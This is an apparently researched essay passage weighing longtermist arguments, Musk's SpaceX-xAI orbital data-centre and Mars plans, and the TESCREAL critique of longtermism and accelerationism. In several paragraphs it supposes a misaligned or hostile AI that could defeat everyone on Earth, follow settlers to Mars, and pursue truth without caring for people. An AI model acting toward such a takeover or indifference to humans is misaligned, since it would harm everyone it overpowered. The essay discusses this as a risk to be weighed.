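Under the lowest estimate, which leaves out space and digital minds, only AI safety beats bednets. The case then rests on the AI figures, for which Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years, well below the 5 per cent median answer in a survey of AI researchers, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that spending reduces the risk by one in 100,000 per $1 billion,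 or 10⁻¹² per $100. Multiplying by 10¹⁴ lives gives an expected 100 lives saved per $100.

With the same 0.1 per cent risk, AI safety would still match bednets if $1 billion prevented only one catastrophe in 400,000. It is less certain that the spending would help at all. If Verdon is right about self-fulfilling fears, some of it could backfire, and by the same calculation, even a slight increase in risk would do enormous expected harm. Greaves and MacAskill respond to a general version of this worry by arguing that it would be too pessimistic to think safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems right for the field as a whole, though not for every project in it.

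Greaves and MacAskill name this kind of estimate as one of the weakest points in their case. Another is what philosophers call fanaticism, the willingness to give up a guaranteed good for a minuscule chance of an enormous one. Suppose you could either save a thousand people for sure or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives on average, but if you take it, you will almost certainly save no one. They point out that society's chances of preventing a catastrophe are much better than that. People wear seat belts to avoid risks of one in a million, and $1 billion spent on AI safety has, on their figures, a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing disaster. For an individual who gives $10,000, the chance is one in ten billion, and they admit that the answer is less clear in that case.

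They also argue that even non-utilitarians ought to act on these conclusions. A person should choose one of the best options available when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is modest and no serious moral rule forbids it. They say this doesn't license atrocities for the sake of the future, because rules against such acts may be close to absolute and there is nearly always another way to do a similar amount of good.

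Even if all this is right, it doesn't settle how much of life longtermism should govern. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) describes the standard case as covering only small sets of risks and choices.

### How "astronomical waste" changed its meaning

Many later writers use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failure rather than from delay. The EA Forum entry collects examples. The researcher Carl Shulman wrote of the expected "Astronomical Waste" if an asteroid wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal wrote that extinction would be an "astronomical waste". LessWrong's *Astronomical waste*, a definition on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, refers to the opportunities people lose "by not colonizing the universe", which could mean the loss from failure or from delay.

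The change is easy to understand, because the paper's title and its most striking number concern delay, while its conclusion concerns extinction, and people who cite it for the conclusion borrow the title. The loss from delay is a rate, measured in lives per second, and is already happening, whereas the loss from failure is a total that humanity will suffer only if something goes permanently wrong. Someone who hears that longtermists want to avoid astronomical waste could reasonably conclude that they want to hurry, when most of them mean nearly the opposite.

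The EA Forum entry suggests using "astronomical waste" for delay and "astronomical stakes" for what humanity could lose by failing. But the terms aren't always used this way. Bostrom gave a talk called "Astronomical stakes" in 2015, and the conference organizers' description in EA Global's *Nick Bostrom* (2015) says he discussed the opportunity costs of delay.

### Are merely possible people owed anything?

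Nearly all the lives in these calculations belong to people who may never exist. If humanity dies out, no one will be left to regret missing the next billion years. Many philosophers therefore think that improving people's lives is good, but that creating additional happy people is neither good nor bad in itself. They call this view neutrality and often trace it to a 1973 article by Jan Narveson.

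Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, disputes MacAskill's comparison between distance in time and distance in space. Plant argues that a stranger on the other side of the world exists whatever we do, while people in the far future are mostly hypothetical, and it is unclear how anyone could harm or benefit them. Our choices also change who will be born. If one policy leads to Angela's birth and another to Bob's, choosing the second may produce a happier person, but it doesn't make anyone's life better than it would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

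*The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya's 2022 essay for Boston Review, shows how much depends on whether neutrality is correct. If 8 trillion people could live over the next million years, then reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8 million lives in expectation, and a longtermist who simply adds up welfare should prefer that to saving a million people today. Setiya replies that if neutrality is correct, the extra lives don't make the world better, so the sum is mistaken. On that view, extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the loss of future lives would not make it trillions of times worse.

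The objection also implies that delay harms no one. If nobody is worse off for never having existed, the empty rooms in Bostrom's opening sentence are no loss to anyone, and Verdon can no longer argue that humanity has a responsibility to the people a larger civilization could support.

Longtermists can answer that some of the most important choices don't affect whether future people exist. If an AI system or a dictator with AI took permanent control, civilization might still spread across the stars, but the takeover would affect how well its inhabitants lived. Greaves and MacAskill therefore think the case for AI safety holds even if extinction is not bad in itself. Beckstead's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* (2014) makes a similar point about existential risks in general, citing a scenario of Bostrom's in which evolution makes life worse for all future generations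 without reducing their number.

Plant could object that our actions would still determine who those future people are. But the same is true of climate change, as Greaves and MacAskill note. Most of the people it will hurt haven't been born, and any serious climate policy will change who they are, yet hardly anyone thinks this excuses governments from acting. This is a strong reply to the non-identity problem, but it doesn't show that extinction is astronomically bad. To show that, longtermists need to either count possible people or find some other reason. Bostrom's 2013 paper quotes one from the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees humanity's future as a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. The idea is attractive, but its weight can't be calculated by multiplying by a number of possible lives such as 10²⁹.

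Other philosophers have attacked neutrality itself. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, builds on John Broome's argument that neutrality is "greedy", because adding neutral lives can cancel out gains and losses to people who already exist. Suppose two people have welfare levels of 3 and 4. Under neutrality, adding a third person at level 1 creates a world, (3, 4, 1), that is no worse than the original. But (3, 3, 3) seems better than (3, 4, 1), because it has more total welfare and more equality. So (3, 3, 3) is also no worse than the original world, even though one of the original people is worse off and the only compensation is a new life that was supposed not to count.

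Gains can disappear in the same way. Neutrality can therefore imply that a peaceful world with many happy descendants is not better than human extinction, even though peace is far better for everyone now alive. Few of Setiya's readers would want to accept that. But Steele's argument leaves such outcomes impossible to rank, so it shows only that neutrality is an awkward way to escape longtermism, not that preventing extinction has astronomical value. She developed the argument further in a chapter of Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's collection *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which includes both supporters and critics of the view.

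Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, asks what else critics must give up if they reject longtermism on moral grounds alone. In a simplified case with invented numbers, one future has ten present people at welfare level 10 and a thousand later people at level 2. In another, the same ten are at level 8 and a thousand different later people are at level 9. The second future has over four times as much total welfare, a much higher average and a smaller gap between the best and worst off. But it is worse for the ten present people and better for nobody who would have existed anyway. A critic who denies that it is better for that reason must also deny that more welfare, a higher average and more equality are enough to make a world better.

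Some critics will accept that consequence, since they think an outcome can't be worse unless it is worse for somebody. Wilkinson suspects that accepting longtermism has less troubling implications. He and Steele advise its opponents to argue about facts instead, such as whether anyone can reliably influence the far future, or whether the expected number of future people is as large as longtermists suppose. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that the number is so large.

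## Tech billionaires' plans for space and AI

Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, has borrowed from both longtermists and accelerationists. In August 2022 he wrote on Twitter that MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* was "a close match for my philosophy", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy*. In February 2026 SpaceX bought Musk's AI company, xAI, and he set out a plan for a million satellites to serve as orbiting data centres. He called this a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", in a memo that Cosmic Log (2026) quoted.

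Accelerationists and longtermists could both support settling space if it made humanity safer and more powerful. But AI is the danger many longtermists worry about most, and Musk plans to pay for settling Mars by building much more of it.

Musk has ties to people who worry about AI. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, for research on AI safety. In March 2023 he signed its open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most powerful systems for six months, and he founded xAI the same year. A writer in The Conversation questioned how closely Musk's philosophy matches MacAskill's, and one tweet about a book is weak evidence either way. He didn't get the idea of going to Mars from longtermism, since he started SpaceX a year before Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste".

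Elon Musk shares longtermists' fear that humanity could lose its whole future. At Davos in January 2026, he described humanity as a "tiny candle of consciousness that could easily go out" (Condon and O'Brien, 2026), and he wants people to live on other planets in case of a disaster on Earth. A longtermist would agree that humanity is fragile and then ask which threat is most likely to end it.

### How far the first step reaches

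SpaceX posted the merger memo, signed by Musk, on its website on 2 February, according to Scientific American. Most of it is about electricity. In the text reproduced in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*, Musk argues that Earth can't meet AI's demand for power without imposing hardship on communities and the environment, so the computers should go to space, where sunlight is nearly constant. Three days later he told an interviewer that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months, "but probably closer to 30", according to Fortune (2026).

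Musk's grander aim in the memo is to "make a sentient sun" and extend "the light of consciousness to the stars". He doesn't say whether he means human consciousness, machine consciousness or both.

He does give enough numbers to check the Kardashev claim. His first target is to launch a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton. That adds 10⁶ × 10⁵ = 10¹¹ watts, or 100 gigawatts, each year. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the share is

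10¹¹ / (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶

or about one part in 3.8 quadrillion. Musk also sees a path to a terawatt a year from Earth. Later, he says, factories on the Moon could build satellites and fling them into deep space with an electromagnetic launcher.

| Stage in the memo | Power added each year | Share of the Sun's output | Compared with humanity's present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First target, from Earth | 100 GW | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.5% |
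| Later target, from Earth | 1 TW | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5% |
| From the Moon | 500–1,000 TW | 1.3–2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 25–50 times |

Musk doesn't say how much power the million satellites would produce together. A generous upper limit is 20 terawatts, about as much power as humanity uses now. This assumes that each satellite weighs 200 tons, the full load Musk expects Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, to carry. At that limit, the satellites would raise humanity's score on Sagan's formula from 0.73 to 0.76 and capture one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output.

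In the lunar stage, ten years of launches at 1,000 terawatts a year would bring humanity to Sagan's Type I. Musk also writes that this stage would harness a "non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power", but at that rate even 1 per cent would take 3.8 billion years. The claim makes sense only if the factories build more factories. If the amount launched doubled every year, the total would match the Sun's output in under 40 years. Nobody has yet built an industry that can reproduce itself on the Moon.

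Even the first target is far off. By Musk's count, the world put about 3,000 tons into orbit in 2025, a record year, and he wants to launch more than 300 times as much.

### Insurance, growth and a share sale

SpaceX sold shares to the public four months after the merger. In the version of its prospectus filed on 1 June, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX describes its mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding "the true nature of the universe" and extending the light of consciousness to the stars. The mission statement does not mention the "sentient sun". The prospectus presents AI as a "truth-seeking" tool for science, and SpaceX expects to start deploying its orbital data centres as early as 2028.

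Two days later SpaceX filed its *S-1/A#2*, which commits the company to reaching "Kardashev Type II status" and to helping protect humanity from "existential risk". A single paragraph of the filing uses the vocabulary of both accelerationists and longtermists. Musk and SpaceX have at least three reasons for wanting these things, and the evidence for those reasons comes from different sources.

The argument for insurance is clearest in the prospectus, where SpaceX says it wants "species-level redundancy" so that humans don't share the fate of the dinosaurs. It lists asteroid impacts, volcanic activity, changes in the Sun and global conflicts as threats, but not AI. Here the light of consciousness plainly means people, whereas the memo's sentient sun could exist without them. Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page fell out over whether such a future without people would be a loss.

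The memo is mainly an argument for growth. Musk assumes that AI should keep expanding and concludes that it must leave Earth because there isn't enough power here. He turns to Mars at the end, as something that data centres will "fund and enable". Verdon would recognize this reasoning, although Musk starts from electricity shortages rather than thermodynamics. Gizmodo reported that SpaceX had already used the Kardashev sentence in January, when it asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch the satellites.

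SpaceX told investors that it had found the largest market in human history, worth $28.5 trillion, of which AI makes up 93 per cent and space about 1 per cent. In 2025, SpaceX and the companies it has since absorbed spent $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings for AI, compared with $3.8 billion for the space business. One of SpaceX's biggest customers is Anthropic, an AI company whose founders left OpenAI largely over safety. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for ground-based computing power, which over a year would equal about 80 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

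SpaceX is also most cautious in the prospectus, since investors can sue over misleading claims. The company warns there that the orbital data centres and the settlements on the Moon and Mars depend on technologies that are unproven or don't exist, and "may not achieve commercial viability". Investors still bought 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), for a total of $75 billion.

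Musk's Mars plans are probably more than sales talk, because they may well put investors off. The finance professor Jay Ritter worries that SpaceX will squander its satellite internet profits on sending people there, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*. Musk's pay also depends on Mars. He will receive a billion extra shares only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values up to $7.5 trillion and there is a "permanent human colony on Mars with at least 1 million inhabitants", according to Fortune (2026). Those shares would be worth $135 billion at the offer price.

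If a settlement is meant as insurance against a catastrophe on Earth, however, its population matters less than whether it could survive without ships from Earth. A million people who needed regular deliveries of medicines and computer chips would satisfy the condition as Fortune quotes it, but they would die soon after a catastrophe on Earth ended those deliveries.

### Bezos and the trillion people

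Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, wants people to live in space habitats rather than on another planet. In a 2019 presentation he imagined a trillion people living across the solar system in giant rotating cylinders, each holding a million people or more. The physicist Gerard O'Neill had developed the idea in the 1970s. Bezos said that a trillion people would include a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins. In his plan, heavy industry would move into space and Earth would become mostly a place to live.

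He dislikes the argument that humanity needs a backup planet, and has said that the plan B for Earth is to make sure plan A works. He argues instead that if energy use rises 3 per cent a year, people would have to cover the whole surface of the Earth with solar panels within a couple of hundred years. His estimate is about right. About half the sunlight that reaches Earth gets down to the surface, and panels that turn a fifth of that into electricity would supply 1.7 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 850 times what humanity uses now. Energy use would reach that level in about 225 years at 3 per cent growth, or in nearly 340 years at 2 per cent, which is closer to the recent rate.

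At 10 kilowatts each, roughly what an American uses today, Bezos's trillion people would use 10¹⁶ watts. That is exactly Sagan's Type I, and only about one part in 38 billion of the Sun's output. The population is a hundred times what Bostrom assumed for biological humans around an average star. Bezos counts possible people much as Bostrom does, but he uses the count to argue for expansion, and existential risk plays little part in his argument.

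Bezos and Musk both expect AI computing to move into orbit, but they disagree about when. In October 2025, Bezos predicted huge data centres in orbit within 10 to 20 years.

### Does Mars protect against extinction?

SpaceX argues in the prospectus that relying on one planet "carries existential risk with a probability of one". This is true over a long enough time, because if a civilization faces the same risk of destruction every century, its chance of surviving shrinks towards zero. But the same reasoning applies to a civilization on two planets, and it doesn't show that there is any hurry.

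The urgency of settling Mars depends on the size of the risk on Earth. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. At that rate, humanity would have an even chance of lasting nearly 700,000 years on Earth alone. Waiting a hundred years to settle Mars would therefore add little risk from natural threats such as asteroids and volcanoes.

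Ord puts most of the risk elsewhere, and he notes that dangers differ in how likely they are to strike several planets at once. A colony helps only if it survives a disaster that destroys civilization on Earth. If q is the chance of such a disaster and c is the chance that it also destroys the colony, the colony reduces the risk of losing everything by q(1 − c). The table combines Ord's estimates of q with invented values of c, and assumes the colony can already survive on its own.

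| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century | Assumed chance that Mars falls too | Reduction in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.0001 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.01 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 0.09 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 50% | 1.7 |
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 99% | 0.1 |

Ord's figures are rough judgements, and many people think his figure for AI is too high or too low. Still, on these numbers the best reason to settle Mars is protection from pandemics, which SpaceX doesn't include in its list of threats. The journey takes six months or more, so it would be an excellent quarantine: a natural or accidental outbreak would become apparent before the ship arrived. The 50 per cent figure allows for the possibility that someone who wanted to kill everybody could send the disease to Mars on purpose.

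Longtermists question the value of a Mars colony even in disasters it would survive. After an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Earth would still have breathable air, water and normal gravity, so a well-stocked bunker here would be easier to live in than a city on Mars, and vastly cheaper. Beckstead argued in a 2015 paper on refuges that even bunkers would help in only a narrow range of disasters, because people in submarines, existing shelters and remote places would already survive many other disasters. Changes in the Sun, another threat SpaceX cites, would also affect Mars.

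Settling space could also create dangers. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, who is not a longtermist, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that anyone able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it, and that colonies may one day have reasons to fight Earth. Ord thinks that spreading out would eventually help a great deal against independent disasters, but would do little about the largest risks of this century.

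Misaligned AI is the clearest example of a danger that could follow people to Mars. An AI system is software, and a radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars. An AI capable of defeating everyone on Earth would also have Earth's factories and rockets. The investor Peter Thiel has described a conversation in which Musk told Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that he was making humanity an interplanetary species. Hassabis replied that "my A.I. will be able to follow you to Mars", according to the transcript in New Savanna (2025). By Thiel's account, Musk went quiet and took until 2024 to absorb the point.

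Thiel tells the story second-hand and uses it to make a political argument. According to UnHerd (2025), he says Musk had hoped Mars would be an alternative to American society, but came to believe that "the socialist US government, the woke AI" would follow him there. His interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Musk might still believe in Mars and have decided to win some battles on Earth first. The share award suggests that Douthat was right. But Hassabis's point doesn't depend on how Musk interpreted it.

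Musk's plan would probably make the colony more exposed to AI. SpaceX expects AI to help people "master the complexity of establishing new civilizations", so settlers would rely on it for essentials such as air and power, where a failure could kill them within hours. Under the memo's plan, there would also be automated factories on the Moon and a large part of the world's computing power already in space. A colony that ran on different, simpler systems might do better, though nobody at SpaceX seems to be planning one. If it had a 10 per cent chance of surviving a hostile AI instead of 1 per cent, the gain would be one percentage point, more than the gain for all the threats SpaceX names combined.

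A Mars city would also come too late to protect people from AI in the next few decades. SpaceX aims to send the first uncrewed ships to Mars by 2030, according to DW, and Musk estimated in 2016 that a self-sustaining city would take 40 to 100 years from the first voyage. On that schedule, the city could not serve as insurance until about 2070 at the earliest, while Musk expects to be running AI in orbit before the end of this decade.

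Musk seems to place his hope in the AI itself, arguing that a system built to seek the truth would find humanity interesting and want to keep it around. SpaceX defines truth seeking as using evidence and logic to pursue what is objectively true. An AI could be very good at this and still not care what happens to people, much as a biologist can be fascinated by mice and still kill them for an experiment.

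For a longtermist, the question is whether the colony's benefits outweigh any danger from the AI business that is supposed to pay for it. On the figures above, even a finished colony would reduce the risk from the threats SpaceX lists by only about 0.1 percentage points. The plan would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the risk from AI from 10 per cent to much more than 10.1 per cent. If pandemics are counted among the threats, the limit is closer to 12 per cent. Musk could fairly answer that other companies will build powerful AI whether or not SpaceX does, so his share of the extra danger may be small. That is a reason to think his data centres do less harm than they seem to, but it doesn't make Mars any better as protection from AI.

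## The critics who see one ideology

In one paragraph of a share filing, SpaceX promised both to reach Type II status and to protect humanity from existential risk. This fits the view of Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who think that accelerationists and longtermists hold versions of a single ideology. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the AI research institute DAIR, and Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years among the longtermists. In 2023 they named the ideology TESCREAL, after the initials of seven futurist movements, and they published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

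The claim looks strongest in terms of Bostrom's own arithmetic, in which a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces existential risk. Truthdig quotes Verdon as giving an AI catastrophe a "zero or near zero probability", although he told Fridman that nobody can calculate it. If the risk is zero, a delay can't reduce it. Someone could therefore accept everything Bostrom says about the value of the future, use Verdon's figure for the danger and conclude that humanity should build AI as fast as possible. The two camps would then agree about what the future is for and disagree only about the probability of catastrophe.

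Calling accelerationism and longtermism one ideology could mean that they share a history, hold the same beliefs, want the same policies or do the same harm. There is fairly good evidence that they share some history and beliefs, but poor evidence that they want the same policies. The argument about harm depends heavily on which movement is meant.

### The seven movements

In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test artificial general intelligence (AGI) for safety because, unlike a system with a specific job, nobody has defined what it is for. To find out why so many companies were trying to build it anyway, they read the writings of leading figures in the field, press investigations into who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They concluded that ideology was a large part of the reason.

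The acronym began as shorthand. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion with Gebru, Torres explained that Bostrom, for one, had ties to almost every movement on the list, and that spelling out such ties for each person had made the paper unmanageable.

| Movement | Central idea | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, and eventually "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
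| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can grow without limit if markets and individuals are free | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform human life beyond recognition | Ray Kurzweil |
| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
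| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the first one | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

According to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres think the seven movements have overlapping members and a common origin in eugenics, and that many of their members expect technology to bring either paradise or doom. They also find discriminatory attitudes throughout the movements and large donations from billionaires. They say the movements' beliefs drive the race to build AGI, but not that everyone who works on AGI holds them.

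Settling space makes the stakes so large. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it. Transhumanists and cosmists imagined new kinds of minds filling the universe, and longtermists made this a moral priority by counting how many there could be. Bostrom's higher estimates reach 10⁵⁸ digital people, more than one planet could plausibly support.

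### The charge of descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers wanted to improve humanity over many generations by controlling who had children. Supporters of the second wave hope to use genetic engineering and other technologies to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres put transhumanism in the second wave. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

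They also argue that some of the old attitudes survived. In the 1990s Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list. He apologized in 2023, but Torres objects that he didn't withdraw the email's claim about race and intelligence. His 2002 paper on existential risks includes the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children and gradually change the species. According to Globaia's digest of the *First Monday* paper, the former effective altruist Carla Cremer reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring people that deducted points for an IQ of 100.

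Many transhumanists would reply that eugenics was wrong mainly because it was coercive, as in forced sterilization, and that they would let each person choose. Torres doubts that people would stay free to refuse once others had enhanced themselves. This worry about transhumanism is reasonable but has little bearing on the astronomical waste argument. Bostrom gave every simulated mind in his calculation the same weight, and the argument does not depend on anyone being enhanced. Longtermism also has intellectual ancestors outside the bundle, including the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

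Even a direct line of descent from eugenics wouldn't show that a view is false. Verdon and bayeslord defend variety with a theorem by Ronald Fisher, a committed eugenicist. Roughly a third of the book containing the theorem is about human heredity and the decline of civilizations, but the theorem is still correct. The history is more useful as a warning about what a community may have failed to question. People who have inherited a high regard for IQ may be too quick to assume that a more intelligent machine could end hunger or war, when these problems often persist for political reasons.

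### Cosmism from Moscow to Silicon Valley

Cosmism is the oldest movement on the list, although Gebru and Torres concentrate on its modern form. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and devout Orthodox Christian, taught that humanity's "common task" was to use science to abolish death and bring every ancestor back to life. Humanity would have to settle other worlds to make room for them all. Fedorov believed the living owed this to the dead, and he distrusted the idea of progress because it let each generation profit from the sacrifices of the one before. Longtermists feel a similar duty to people who don't exist yet.

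Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) studied as a teenager in the library where Fedorov worked, and in 1903 he published the equation engineers still use to calculate how much propellant a rocket needs. He imagined people living in habitats around the Sun. In a 1926 plan, almost forty years before Kardashev, he combined a star's worth of power with an astronomical population. He expected the population of the solar system to reach 100 billion times that of Earth before people had to spread across the Milky Way. About 2 billion people were alive at the time, so that meant 2 × 10²⁰ people, and the Sun's total output would give each of them nearly 2 megawatts.

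His views also support the critics' suspicions. He favoured selective breeding and thought advanced beings should painlessly eliminate forms of life they judged imperfect. In 1928 he published an essay called "The Will of the Universe", although Verdon may well have arrived at his similar phrase independently.

Soviet scholars began grouping such thinkers as "Russian cosmists" only in the 1970s. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence", took up the name in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Its ten convictions include the claims that humans will merge with technology, that many uploaded minds will choose virtual worlds and that science will fulfil most of religion's promises. Goertzel also shared Fedorov's hope of resurrecting the dead, which he expected people to do one day by "copying them to the future". He credited most of the ten convictions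 to Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist writer.

That makes Prisco a good judge of what counts as cosmism. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he wrote that extropy, futurism and cosmism are "strongly related in spirit" and guessed that e/acc was a new instance of that spirit. It gave him the same feeling as the Extropian mailing list had in the 1990s. He agreed with Verdon and bayeslord that people should follow the "will of the universe" and that minds will eventually have to leave biology behind to spread through it, but he was less sure of their physics.

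Prisco's endorsement shows that a cosmist liked e/acc, but not that e/acc came from cosmism. Verdon provides better evidence. He has said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism, according to Truthdig, and the name of his company, Extropic, recalls the Extropians. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s, so the Extropian mailing list is probably the best-documented common source of the two camps.

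Accelerationism and longtermism have partly different intellectual origins. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes accelerationism as overlapping with other futurist communities but having features of its own, and traces the idea of hyperstition to it. Verdon uses that idea against people who worry about AI. Nick Land, who helped develop hyperstition, has no comparable place in the history of longtermism.

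### How much the two camps believe in common

Gebru suggested that they might have to add e/acc to the TESCREAL acronym, but Torres later decided against it in the Truthdig essay on e/acc. Torres argued that e/acc and the "doomers" are both already variants of the TESCREAL movement, so neither needs its own letter, and called their quarrel a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put the two groups an inch apart, and both about three feet from the field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as biased algorithms and the exploitation of workers.

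Torres has many quotations to support this. MacAskill writes in *What We Owe the Future* that if people are sufficiently well off, a civilization twice as large is twice as good. In an appendix to *The Precipice*, Ord adds a Type IV to the Kardashev scale, a civilization with the power of the whole observable universe, or 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The institute Yudkowsky founded in 2000 originally aimed to accelerate the arrival of AI. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was a version of e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger, who works at the institute, replied that the term for that was "doomer".

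Ozy Brennan concedes much of this in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk* and the best-known reply to Gebru and Torres. Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Democrats and Republicans. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and the right to criticize leaders. Likewise, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to determine it and that humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label is useful for pointing out such assumptions to people who have never heard of them.

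Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. The distinction matters because *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) defines longtermism as libertarian transhumanism plus space expansion, on a utilitarian foundation. Bostrom nearly fits that definition, but Greaves and MacAskill don't need most of it, since their case for AI safety still works on their lowest estimate, in which everyone stays on Earth and nobody is digital.

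The two camps agree more about what is possible than about why it would be good. MacAskill wants a large civilization only if its people live well, while Verdon distrusts happiness as a goal. Ord's Type IV describes how much power the universe contains, which doesn't make capturing it a goal. Andreessen fits the critics' single ideology least. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats his claim that slowing AI leads to deaths as a "longtermist obligation". But he is talking about people who die in car crashes and pandemics, and his argument would be the same if humanity never left Earth.

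If Verdon came to believe that AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, he wouldn't necessarily join the longtermists. He might still think that a government strong enough to stop AI was worse. The single-number version of the critics' argument shows how a longtermist could become an accelerationist, but the reverse is much less certain.

### Opposite policies

Torres regards the disagreement over regulation as small next to the common vision, but for anyone deciding what to do about AI, it is the largest difference. Yudkowsky wants an international ban on the most powerful systems, with military strikes on data centres if a country breaks it, while Verdon wants those systems in as many hands as possible. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) finds that longtermism can lead people to criticise technological ambitions out of worry about existential risk, or can reinforce those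 ambitions by making AGI seem necessary for humanity's future.

Policy positions also don't follow the TESCREAL label neatly. Brennan points out that Torres, the label's chief critic, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, like Yudkowsky. On the most important practical question, Torres is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Verdon. Politicians also see a difference. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that in September 2026 an account linked to the US Department of War posted that the country would "NEVER be an effective altruist country".

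The critics have a better argument when they look at what people have done instead of what those people recommend. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organizations that study existential risk, invested early in DeepMind. Musk and Altman warned about AI and then helped found OpenAI. Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, according to Gebru. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, concludes that fear of an apocalypse has driven such people to try to build AGI first. In these cases, longtermist fears seem to have produced something close to what accelerationists wanted.

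This is uncomfortable for longtermists, though it has little bearing on those who never joined AI companies and have spent years asking governments to restrain them. It also doesn't show how much of the race longtermists caused. Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want profits, and Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

Some critics suspect that warnings about AI are a cover for other aims. In *Red Lines*, Wallens (2026) argues that talk of a rogue AI apocalypse conceals tech industrialists' reactionary aims. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) describes the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic as an apparently coordinated effort by people in the TESCREAL movement. But campaigners in every movement coordinate publicity. And while an executive could use frightening predictions to make a product seem powerful,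 a company would gain little from a warning that persuaded governments to close it down.

### Do cosmic aims crowd out present harms?

Gebru and Torres argue that the race to build AGI is already hurting people. Companies train enormous models on data they can't fully document, use large amounts of energy and water, and exploit the workers who label the data, and marginalized groups are harmed most. Gebru and Torres say these companies call themselves AI safety organizations, which lets them appear to protect humanity and avoid blame for what they are doing now. This is a strong criticism of AI companies, and anyone who wants faster AI should have an answer to it, but it applies less well to people who want the companies to stop.

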